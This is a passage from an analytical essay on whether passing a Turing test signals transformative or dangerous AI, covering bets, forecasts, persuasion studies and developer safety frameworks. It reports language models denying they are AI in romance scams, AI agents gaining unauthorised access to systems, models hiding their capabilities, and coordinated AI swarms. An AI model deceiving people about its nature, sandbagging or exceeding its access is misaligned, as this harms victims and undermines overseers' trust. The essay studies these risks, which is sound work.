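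Kurzweil could reply that his argument was never about undergraduates making small talk, since he limits the second step to a "properly designed" test with a competent judge. This limit is reasonable, but it can make the argument circular. If a machine passes and turns out to be unintelligent, one can always blame the judge or the design, so no result could count against the second step. The only protection is to fix the design beforehand. The wager does this, but it doesn't require the competent judges his argument depends on. Unless the committee chooses its judges very well, his argument is therefore about a stricter test than the one he has bet on, a problem Barnett's terms don't have.

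### The confederates set the ceiling

A second limit is that a pass cannot show that the machine is more skilled than the human confederates it competes with, however good the judges or long the test. If a judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem and the confederate has no idea how to start, the machine can also fail without giving itself away. A question helps the judge only if the confederate can answer it or fails at it in a recognisably human way.

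The wager doesn't specify how sophisticated the confederates must be, so they may be ordinary people. A machine that matched them would not have shown that it could do a scientist's work, so its pass would be almost irrelevant to Karnofsky's science condition. The pass would be more relevant to the work condition, because ordinary people do most of the world's jobs. But the test involves only conversation, while people learn those jobs over months.

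The same limit undermines Kurzweil's claim that a machine that passes must already be far better than people in most fields. He is right that a machine with superhuman abilities would have to hide them to pass, but passing doesn't show that a machine has such abilities. A judge can't tell from the transcript whether a machine is bad at mathematics or only pretending to be. Goostman passed as a boy who knew little, and the program's actual knowledge was limited too. Evidence of superhuman ability has to come from outside the test, when someone asks the machine to do its best.

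Kurzweil has since given a definition of AGI that demands more than passing the Turing test. Marcus (2024), in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, published an email in which Kurzweil defines AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". Kurzweil treats writing like the best human poets as a higher bar that may take longer. A system that met his definition would have to do the work of lawyers, chemists and translators. A Turing test requires the machine to pass as only one person, so a machine posing as a translator can decline to answer chemistry questions.

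Barnett's rules raise the level of ability that a pass could demonstrate, perhaps unintentionally. His confederates must be experts on AI too, and most such experts can presumably read code and follow a statistical argument, so a judge can reasonably expect the same of every candidate. A pass would then be some evidence of professional skill in a field that matters for further progress in AI. However, the machine has to outrank only a fifth of the confederates, and it could pose as an expert on AI policy who hasn't programmed for years.

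Samotsvety made the test much harder still by letting the human confederate consult experts. If the judge asks about organic synthesis, the confederate can ask a chemist, and the machine has to answer comparably well. This is the only version in which a pass would be good evidence of expert knowledge across many fields. But Samotsvety told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" instead of literally, to avoid edge cases, so their dates are better read as forecasts of when a very capable machine will exist than of when one will pass this exact test.

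### Two hours and a month

The length of the test limits what it can show about reliability. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, 80 times as long as a two-hour interview. Suppose that a machine has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious mistake without noticing it in any two hours of work. It would complete 19 out of 20 interviews without such a mistake but, if the mistakes are independent, only about one in 60 month-long projects.

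To complete half of its month-long projects without such a mistake, the machine would have to make one in fewer than 0.9 per cent of two-hour stretches. An organiser would need about 350 consecutive interviews without a mistake to be 95 per cent sure of this. The machine gives nine interviews in a three-trial session of the wager, and nine without a mistake would rule out only a mistake rate above about 28 per cent at the same level of confidence.

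This calculation is unfavorable to the machine because many mistakes that would spoil an interview get corrected over a month of work. A worker can reread a draft, run the program again or ask a colleague. But the interview doesn't show whether the machine can correct its mistakes this way, because finding a mistake it made two weeks ago is a separate skill from answering well now.

Mistakes can even help a machine pass a Turing test. The wrong sum in Turing's sample exchange makes the respondent seem human, though it would be a fault in bookkeeping. Typing errors have the same effect. Developers preparing a machine for the test will want it to make plausible mistakes that they would try to eliminate if they were preparing it for work. The same underlying model could serve both purposes, but its test score reflects only its preparation for the test.

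A two-hour test also reveals little about learning on the job. Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, described GPT-4 in an undated note as "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". He thought it could do almost any short intellectual task as well as a well-educated teenager, and often much better. The amnesia would matter in a job, where a new employee gradually learns which customers pay late and which manager wants to see every figure, and is far more useful after a year than on the first day. A model that started each conversation afresh could still do well in a two-hour interview, because the whole interview would fit into what it can take in at once.

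### Cost and hands

Karnofsky's work condition requires the machine to cost about as much as the people it replaces. None of the Turing-test criteria limits cost. Kurzweil's rules allow a computer to use "any form of technology", so his side could run a data centre for each conversation, as long as the replies arrived at a human pace. That expense might be worthwhile to win a famous bet, but not to replace a receptionist. The cost of running a given model tends to fall, so this objection is mostly about how long after a pass the cost condition would be met, which still matters to a forecast.

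Physical work is a more lasting obstacle. A text conversation cannot show whether a machine could lay bricks, harvest fruit or turn a patient in bed. The harder Metaculus list requires a robot to assemble a model car for roughly this reason. Kapor also stressed the body, but as a reason a machine would fail the test. For anyone interested in economic effects, the body matters more after a pass, because a machine that can discuss plumbing knowledgeably still can't fix a pipe without one.

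This counts less against Karnofsky's science condition, because some research happens largely at a keyboard and people could carry out the experiments that a machine designed, although he emphasises research that a machine could do unaided. A machine without hands could also meet the second half of the work condition if desk jobs accounted for enough of the world's wages. The gap between a pass and transformative capability is therefore wider for most ordinary jobs than for theoretical research.

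### Does superiority follow equality?

Kurzweil's fourth step treats equality with people as a threshold, after which machines' other advantages take effect. Language models had some of those advantages before they seemed human. GPT-4.5 was trained on far more text than any person could read, and it replied so quickly that Jones and Bergen had to slow it down, yet without a persona prompt judges still usually recognised it as a machine. Passing the test did not suddenly make these advantages more powerful.

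One can defend the fourth step by requiring that the machine really equal a human worker. If it could do everything an ordinary worker can do at a desk, over months and at a low price, its owner could run a million copies at once and share what any copy learned with all the others. That would very probably be transformative, since desk work accounts for a large share of all wages and includes most of the work of improving AI. Under this assumption, the fourth and fifth steps seem fairly strong. The third step is the weak one, because even a long conversation doesn't show that a machine can equal a worker in this way.

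### Machines that pass and machines that are useful

The results so far show that a model can pass an easy test without being transformative. LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-4.5 both passed the five-minute test with a persona, but neither could do half the world's paid work unaided or replace a team of scientists. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, which a company would be unlikely to do with a transformative model.

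The absence of an economic boom doesn't by itself discredit the milestone, because new technologies take time to affect the economy. The industrial revolution took decades, and only about a year and a half has passed since the preprint. But the five-minute test still fails as a milestone, because the work condition concerns what a machine is able to do, and these two models weren't able to do it on the day they passed.

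Evidence that powerful machines would fail the test is harder to interpret. By 2026, AI systems were doing long software projects and mathematical work that would take people far more than two hours. None of these systems is known to have passed a long adversarial Turing test, but nobody seems to have given them one, so the lack of a pass doesn't count as a failure.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with and without a persona prompt is more informative. The prompt doubled the model's score in the five-minute games but did not improve its knowledge of chemistry or its programming. If the score can double while ability stays the same, a low score is poor evidence that the ability is missing. Zhang and colleagues found that skill at imitation had very little to do with benchmark scores, which suggests the same thing across different models.

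Passing the test isn't necessary for transformative capability under any of the criteria, as Samotsvety conceded about its own. A machine could run laboratories superbly and still fail the test by answering "yes" when a judge asks whether it is a machine. If it were capable enough in every field, it could probably pass with preparation. But Karnofsky's definition also covers systems that are superhuman in a few important domains and poor elsewhere, and no persona prompt would make those pass.

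### How much a pass should change one's mind

A pass can be good evidence of transformative capability without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose someone thinks a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative. Suppose also that a transformative model would pass a certain test 60 per cent of the time, since it might be bad at imitating a person.

If less capable models pass half the time, as they do, roughly, in the five-minute games with a good persona prompt, a pass should raise the probability that a machine has transformative capability only from 10 to 12 per cent. If they pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass should raise it from 10 to 57 per cent, and a failure should lower it to between 4 and 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a pass is more informative when machines without transformative capability rarely manage one.

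On this basis the forms of the test differ a good deal.

| Form of the test | What a pass would show | Relation to transformative capability |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, ordinary judges | The machine can write like a plausible stranger | Clearly not sufficient, and close to uninformative |
| Loebner silver | The same for longer, perhaps under better questioning | Not sufficient, weakly correlated |
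| Kapor–Kurzweil wager | The machine can sustain a character for two hours beside people who may be quite ordinary | Probably not sufficient. The correlation depends on the judges |
| Two hours with pictures and sound, from the harder Metaculus list | The machine can also handle images and audio in conversation | Probably not sufficient. The correlation again depends on the judges |
| Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test | The machine can handle short text tasks that experts choose to expose it | Probably not sufficient, but strongly correlated |
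| Samotsvety's test against a person with experts | The machine has expert knowledge in many fields | Closest to sufficient for the science condition |

The lower rows are guesses about untried tests. The correlation between passing and capability could also weaken over time. The first machine to pass Barnett's test might do so because it is extremely capable, but a later team could train a weaker model specifically on published transcripts, and that model's pass would be less evidence of capability.

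### What the defenders can still say

Defenders of the milestone can correctly answer that only the weak forms have been refuted. They did not invent the strong forms to explain away an embarrassing result. Kurzweil published the wager's rules in 2002, and Metaculus opened Barnett's question in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Both men required a two-hour test at a time when no machine could have fooled a good judge for ten minutes. A pass after a few minutes of small talk has little bearing on their claim.

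Defenders of the test can also point out that employers often hire people for years of work after an afternoon of interviews. An interview, like a Turing test, samples only a tiny part of the work, but it still has some value. If a two-hour interview can identify a good engineer, then perhaps a two-hour conversation with several experts can identify a machine that could do engineering.

The comparison with job interviews is the best reply to the objection about length, but it assumes that abilities tend to occur together, as they do in people, and this may not be true of machines. Someone who can explain clearly why a bridge design will fail has usually spent years working on bridges, and is very likely to remember decisions they made a few days ago. The interviewer tests the explanation and assumes the rest. A language model may have learned to explain bridges without ever having finished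 a design, so its explanation is weaker evidence of its other abilities. Kapor had a similar worry about machines that learned from books, although he expected the gaps to show in the conversation itself.

Researchers could measure how well a machine's conversation predicts its work. They could give several models Barnett's test, then assign each a month of real work of the kind its character claimed to do, with a budget and no human help. If the models that passed also finished the work, and those that failed did not, the defenders' claim would have its first direct support. A model that talked like an engineer for two hours but couldn't complete an engineering project would be the first counterexample to the strong form.

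## Whether the criterion tracks dangerous capabilities

Whether the milestone is a useful warning depends on the danger. A machine can be dangerous without being able to do a month of a person's work. A fraudster may only need it to sound like a real person for a few messages at a time, and a Turing test measures that ability fairly directly. The test is much less informative about the dangers that AI developers now watch most closely, such as attacking computer systems, helping with biological weapons, acting unsupervised for long periods and automating AI research.

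### Passing as a person

Jones called the test a game about lying, and he and Bergen regard it as an exacting measure of one kind of deception, making people believe that a machine is a real person. They warn that models that can do this could help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up money, passwords or access) and with spreading misinformation. Bergen told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to get others to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

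The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this worry much further in a May 2023 Atlantic article, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He called machines that pass for people "counterfeit people" and considered them the most dangerous artifacts in history. He thought they would do enormous damage to trust even if everyone learned how to expose them. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and he expected counterfeit people either to talk citizens into policies that left them open to more manipulation or to make them stop listening altogether.

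Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He proposed a watermark like the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, with software in phones and computers to warn users about fakes, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled it. A watermark requirement would be hard to enforce on downloadable models because users can change the software that adds the mark.

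Some Daily Nous readers thought Dennett had undercut himself, since he had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behavior. Another reader replied that whether a machine has beliefs is a separate question from whether it may masquerade as a human. That seems right, since Dennett's argument depends only on the deception.

Deceiving fraud victims can also take much less skill than passing Barnett's long test, because the victims aren't experts looking for a machine. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which a stranger builds an emotional bond over weeks of messages and then steers the victim into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers, and five victims. The insiders said language models were already widely used.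 In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent handled routine conversations of the kind a model could take over.

Gressel and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment with 22 participants. They told each one to expect conversations with two people, but one of the two was a language model. Participants trusted the model more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, against 18 per cent for the human operator. The gap is only about six people, if everyone received both requests, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the model kept up the pretence all week. A Turing-test judge has at most a few hours but knows that a machine may be present, so passing the test and succeeding at fraud require somewhat different abilities.

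Existing safeguards did little to stop this. Models from all the major vendors denied being AI even when explicitly prompted to disclose it, and popular safety filters flagged none of the scam dialogues. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to each message looking like ordinary friendly conversation.

Mass-produced identities are even further removed from what the Turing test measures. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. One operator could run thousands of these agents. People base their opinions partly on what others seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices could create a false consensus.

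Each member of such a swarm has to pass for human, though perhaps only in a comment or two. A Turing test examines one machine in one conversation, so it would not show whether a thousand machines could coordinate for months. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that the components are already emerging, but that there is no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Even a large swarm would not necessarily influence people. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's human-run Twitter operation of 2016, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

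### Persuasion without impersonation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) suggests that passing for a person and changing people's minds are separate skills. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

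The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters, and all but the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far they shifted opinions, in points relative to the control group, and the AI's lead over them.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
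| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from the second experiment. These debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

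These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change most people's views permanently, though nobody yet knows what repeated conversations would do.

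The most useful result for judging the Turing test is that the AI seemed more human but was less persuasive when it had to match the debaters' length and speed. Normally it sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its lead over the coached debaters.

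Preparing a machine for a Turing test involves much the same change. Jones and Bergen delayed their models' replies, and their best persona was a slangy introvert who showed little knowledge. Such a character would probably be a poor advocate for a policy, since the number of claims a persuader made was a strong predictor of success. (Whether the claims were true mattered less, which is a danger no Turing test would detect.)

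Hackenburg and colleagues neither told participants whether their partner was human nor asked them to guess, so their study can't show how much believing the partner is human matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides better evidence. In that study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Between 98 and 99 per cent knew it was an AI, even in the group that saw no label. The chatbot still moved that group's opinions by 12.6 points.

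A prominent AI label made no meaningful difference, with a shift of 13.1 points. The shift fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its purpose and the order to conceal it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) had found the same lack of a labeling effect for single written messages. Its 1,601 American participants moved by nearly 10 points on average, with no significant difference whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

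An AI can persuade people who know it is an AI, and hiding its purpose seems to matter more than hiding its identity. Romance fraud is different because the victim believes they are in a relationship with a real person, and a scam that depends on this belief would probably fail if the victim learned the truth. A Turing test is therefore a reasonable measure of the skill needed for fraud under a false identity, but a poor measure of the skill needed for political persuasion by an AI that discloses what it is.

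### What developers measure

AI developers do not base their safety rules on the Turing test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a more serious Critical level. The table paraphrases the High levels quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

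| Area | High level | What a Turing-test judge could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Almost nothing, since a machine posing as an ordinary person would hide such knowledge |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish | Whether it can discuss code, if its character is a programmer |
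| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Whether it can do a short research task in text |

Most of these abilities involve tools and many steps, which a text conversation does not include. The biological threshold concerns knowledge that can be conveyed in conversation, but a machine can improve its chance of passing the test by withholding that knowledge.

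In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws, even in many well-defended systems, and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company released it two days later with stronger protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI designed the additional safety work to stop malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

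Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. The danger from autonomous action is also real, since AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in several incidents in 2026.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and threats from chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported in April that the company would stop evaluating persuasion specifically, although recent models had reached "medium" risk. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

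OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion is probably least likely to meet the last condition, because opinions change gradually and can change back. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that persuasion can be measured. The Turing test is most closely related to a group of dangers that OpenAI's framework no longer tracks, so the test has some value as a supplement to it.

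Axios also reported that the 2025 update added a category for models that could conceal their capabilities. The Turing test overlaps with this category because a modern model has to feign ignorance to pass. A pass against expert judges would show that the model can hide abilities from people who are looking for them. However, it would be doing so on instruction, and safety evaluators worry more about a model that hides its abilities without being told to. A Turing test can't show whether a model would do that.

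### Would a system that met the Metaculus conditions be dangerous?

People nevertheless draw conclusions about danger from forecasts that use the Turing test. Greg_Colbourn (2026) argued in *AI Risk timelines*, a forum post from January, that the world's deadline for a treaty against superintelligent AI should be the year by which AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving. By his reading of the forecasts, that year was 2026.

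A user called fergusq objected that the forecasts did not measure dangerous capabilities. Apart from the Turing test, the conditions for weakly general AI are narrow tasks, and a machine that can do school mathematics and play an old Atari game is not dangerous. He accepted that an ideal adversarial test would be very hard for an AI. But the result depends heavily on the judges and confederates, so he would treat a reported pass as only limited evidence of generality.

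Greg_Colbourn replied that a single system has to meet all the conditions, so it would have to be general enough for many other tasks. He argued that these would include AI research, and that an AI that could do it would soon improve itself far beyond human control. He added this step to his post after fergusq pointed out that it was missing.

The argument then depended on what "unified" meant. fergusq noted that the terms don't prohibit training one network on all the listed tasks. Someone could take GPT-5, for example, and train it further on the exam questions, the pronoun puzzles and the game. The result would be a unified system, but it might be no better at anything else, or even worse. Colbourn agreed but said nobody seemed to be doing this.

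fergusq is right about the wording, because nothing in either list implies that a qualifying system could improve itself or attack anyone. Colbourn's practical argument is also reasonable. A company's general-purpose model is more likely to qualify first than a model trained for the list, and it could well have dangerous abilities. But it could have had them for years before anyone tested it on Montezuma's Revenge. If Colbourn is right that generality brings danger, a system might meet the list's criteria only after the danger has arrived, which makes the list a bad deadline for preventing it.

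Colbourn and fergusq nearly agreed on a better target. Colbourn wrote that the ability most relevant to his worry was doing AI research as well as the top people at AI companies, but that by the time an AI could do that and the question resolved, the world may already have passed the point of no return. fergusq replied that it would still make most sense to forecast automated AI research directly, or a good indicator of it. A useful warning has to come before the full demonstration, as it did in August when OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

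### False alarm and false calm

Someone who uses a Turing-test pass as a warning of dangerous capabilities may be alarmed by a pass that changes little, or wrongly reassured because nobody has certified one.

The 2025 preprint is a good example of the first danger. Its headline result was new, but the scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed between 2022 and 2025 were already describing the use of language models. Announcing such a result can usefully make people more careful about strangers online, but it doesn't make the models more dangerous.

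A false alarm uses up attention, and people who have heard several may ignore a real one. It can also lead to the wrong remedy. If the problem seems to be that people can't recognise a machine, the obvious remedy is a label. The EU AI Act's disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested that approach only days earlier, the label did not reduce persuasion. A government that imposed a drastic ban because of a five-minute test would do far more harm.

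A Metaculus forecast provides a clearer example of false reassurance. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI was August 2028. Anyone who took that date as the start of serious danger would have believed they had two years left. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced that a model had reached its Critical cyber level. The forecasters weren't necessarily wrong, since their question was about a different set of abilities, but using their answer as a safety forecast would have been a mistake.

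The absence of a pass is very weak evidence that no model has dangerous abilities, because hardly anybody runs long tests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model with some dangerous ability already exists. Suppose also that the chance that nobody has certified a pass on a long test is 95 per cent if such a model exists and 99.9 per cent if it doesn't. Learning that there has been no certified pass should then lower the 20 per cent only to about 19. These figures are invented, but no plausible figures would justify much reassurance while testing is so rare.

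On this evidence, false calm seems more harmful than a false alarm. People can usually correct a false alarm by checking what the model can do, whereas an attack on a hospital's computers does damage whether or not anyone expected it. This assumes a modest response to an alarm, such as more testing or better security. If every pass led to a worldwide halt in AI development, the two errors might do much more similar amounts of harm.

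A defender of the milestone can answer that a pass in a hard test is a reason to worry, but that people should conclude nothing from the lack of one. Turing himself thought that a machine might lose the game and still deserve to be called a thinking machine. This position is consistent, but it is difficult to combine with a countdown, because people may relax when they see a clock that shows years remaining.

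The defender's better argument is that anybody can organise a Turing test, and an outsider can read the transcripts and disagree with the verdict. OpenAI, by contrast, writes its own thresholds, decides when a model has crossed them, and was able to drop persuasion from the list. For impersonation, at least, an independent test would be a valuable check on the companies. It would have to be repeated with each important model and include both experts who expect a machine and people who don't, since fraudsters contact people who aren't expecting one.

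## What other AGI bets and forecasts use instead

Some forecasts of AGI have no resolution criterion. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closed its October 2026 edition with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will mark it, since Benaich doesn't define AGI. Benaich marks his own predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He marks a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

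Other forecasters and bettors have written their conditions down. None of the criteria below requires a machine to pass for human.

### Lists of tasks

In late May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, named five things that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029:

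- watch a film and explain who the characters are and what drives them
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without gluing together existing libraries
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check

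Musk would win if AI could do at least three. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, because three separate systems would obviously not be general.

The composite questions on Metaculus require a system to meet every condition, so the date depends on the slowest one. Marcus's rule requires only three, so a system could satisfy it without completing the kitchen task.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, others joined in, and the pool reached $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the Kapor–Kurzweil wager. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) described the offer on 3 June. Musk had not replied by then or four days later, when Marcus updated his letter, and there is no sign that he has accepted since.

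Musk might have been the favourite. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows a 96 per cent chance that more than two of Marcus's five achievements will come before 2030. But a September 2025 copy of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* links to a market where traders gave Marcus a 68 per cent chance of being right about at least half of his predictions for 2029. If that market concerns the same list, Musk's side had only a 32 per cent chance. The gap may come partly from the requirement for a single system and partly from doubt about who decides the outcome. The creator of the main Manifold market plans to resolve it by "general consensus" and won't bet on it, because that standard is not well defined.

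Marcus later offered Musk another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, this one against human-superior AGI arriving by the end of 2025. Musk had forecast an AI smarter than any one human for 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tracker, lists that forecast as missed.

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. They kept four of the five earlier tasks, dropping cooking so that the bet would not depend on robotics. The new tasks are to master a new video game within hours, write legal briefs without inventing cases, write obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, and produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre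 screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the last three. A reader commented that any of those three would show substantially more than AGI. If so, Brundage could lose even if a machine could do every ordinary desk job by 2027, because it might still fail all three.

Marcus has staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would normally need to be more than 91 per cent sure of winning. But both men have pledged to donate the money whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. Metaculus users were less confident than Brundage and gave him a 17 per cent chance of winning in the January 2025 copy, although only 54 people had made a forecast.

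The bet has unusually good arrangements for settling it. A panel that both men accept can consult anyone and take months to decide. It can also credit AI with a task that nobody has attempted, if success would have taken only about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This avoids the problem of the neglected Atari game in the weakly general list. The drawback is that the panel may have to judge hypothetical achievements, such as whether a book that AI never wrote would have deserved a Pulitzer.

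Precise conditions take work to write, as the proof task shows. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, the two bettors narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas, and the system must convert all of them correctly. The papers may quote only results that are already in formal libraries or can be traced back to them with a limited amount of extra reading. That limit is still marked "TBA". There is no public report that either bettor has conceded.

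### Benchmark scores

The only settled bet here rested mostly on benchmarks. In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away at more than 30 per cent. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a set date. The odds were even for the start of 2026, and three to one in their favour for the start of 2030. Three months later, Barnett opened the Metaculus question on a long adversarial Turing test.

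He soon came to regret most of the list.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| More than 80% on every task in the MMLU exam | Guessing scores 25%, so 80% does not show great competence |
| A training run of more than 10^30 operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there in time |
| More than 90% on the MATH problem set, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are simple |
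| More than 80% of competition-level APPS problems at the first attempt | Incorrect programs can pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away | Still a good choice |
| Tesla cars that make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not very far, since most people drive much more in a lifetime |

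Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, both more than two years before the first deadline. Their opponents needed only two of the seven milestones. Even if each milestone had just a one in four chance, and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 56 per cent.

Critics had complained that the offer didn't contradict the post. Anyone taking the 2030 version had to be more than 75 per cent sure of winning, but the post's probability for its own scenario was only 30 per cent. Barnett answered that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so someone who thought AGI might be close should have found them very likely. He was probably right, which also means he learned little about AGI from losing the bet. Over two years, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about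 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition.

A benchmark score also depends on the conditions of the test. For the MATH problems, Barnett and Besiroglu banned calculators and tools that run code, because a model with that help rarely has to find a clever solution. Suppose two people bet on whether a model would get 90 per cent of those problems right, but did not mention calculators. If the model reached 90 per cent only with a calculator, both could claim to have won.

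### Making money

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a replacement for the Turing test in 2023. He told Bloomberg it was "totally unclear" whether the original was a meaningful milestone, because it shows nothing about what a system understands or whether it can plan. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) describes his "modern Turing test", which gives an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million. The AI has to invent a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and put the product on sale.

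Suleyman meant his test to measure "artificial capable intelligence" rather than AGI. A report of his proposal, quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, describes this as programs that set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. He expected a program to pass within two years, by mid-2025. Nobody seems to have published a pass, and Metaculus users gave only about a 12 per cent chance of one before 2030.

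The sum of money in Suleyman's test is easy to check, but the test is far too hard as a measure of ordinary ability. Hackaday objected that by this standard most people aren't intelligent either. The test may also be too easy to pass by luck. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding with any one business, someone who used it to launch 100 independent businesses would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A bet on the test should therefore limit the number of attempts or count the losses from failed businesses.

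A looser financial standard can let people declare AGI achieved whenever they want. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, considers AGI already achieved. His standard was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app succeeds only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

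Another approach is to bet on the whole economy. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer challenged Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, to a bet on the next three years. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* gives the stake as $5,000, with deBoer betting that AI will not meaningfully disrupt the economy, which will remain basically "normal". A bet like this concerns what people care about, but economic figures also respond to recessions, wars and interest rates, and they show disruption from AI only after it is well under way.

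### Doing people's jobs

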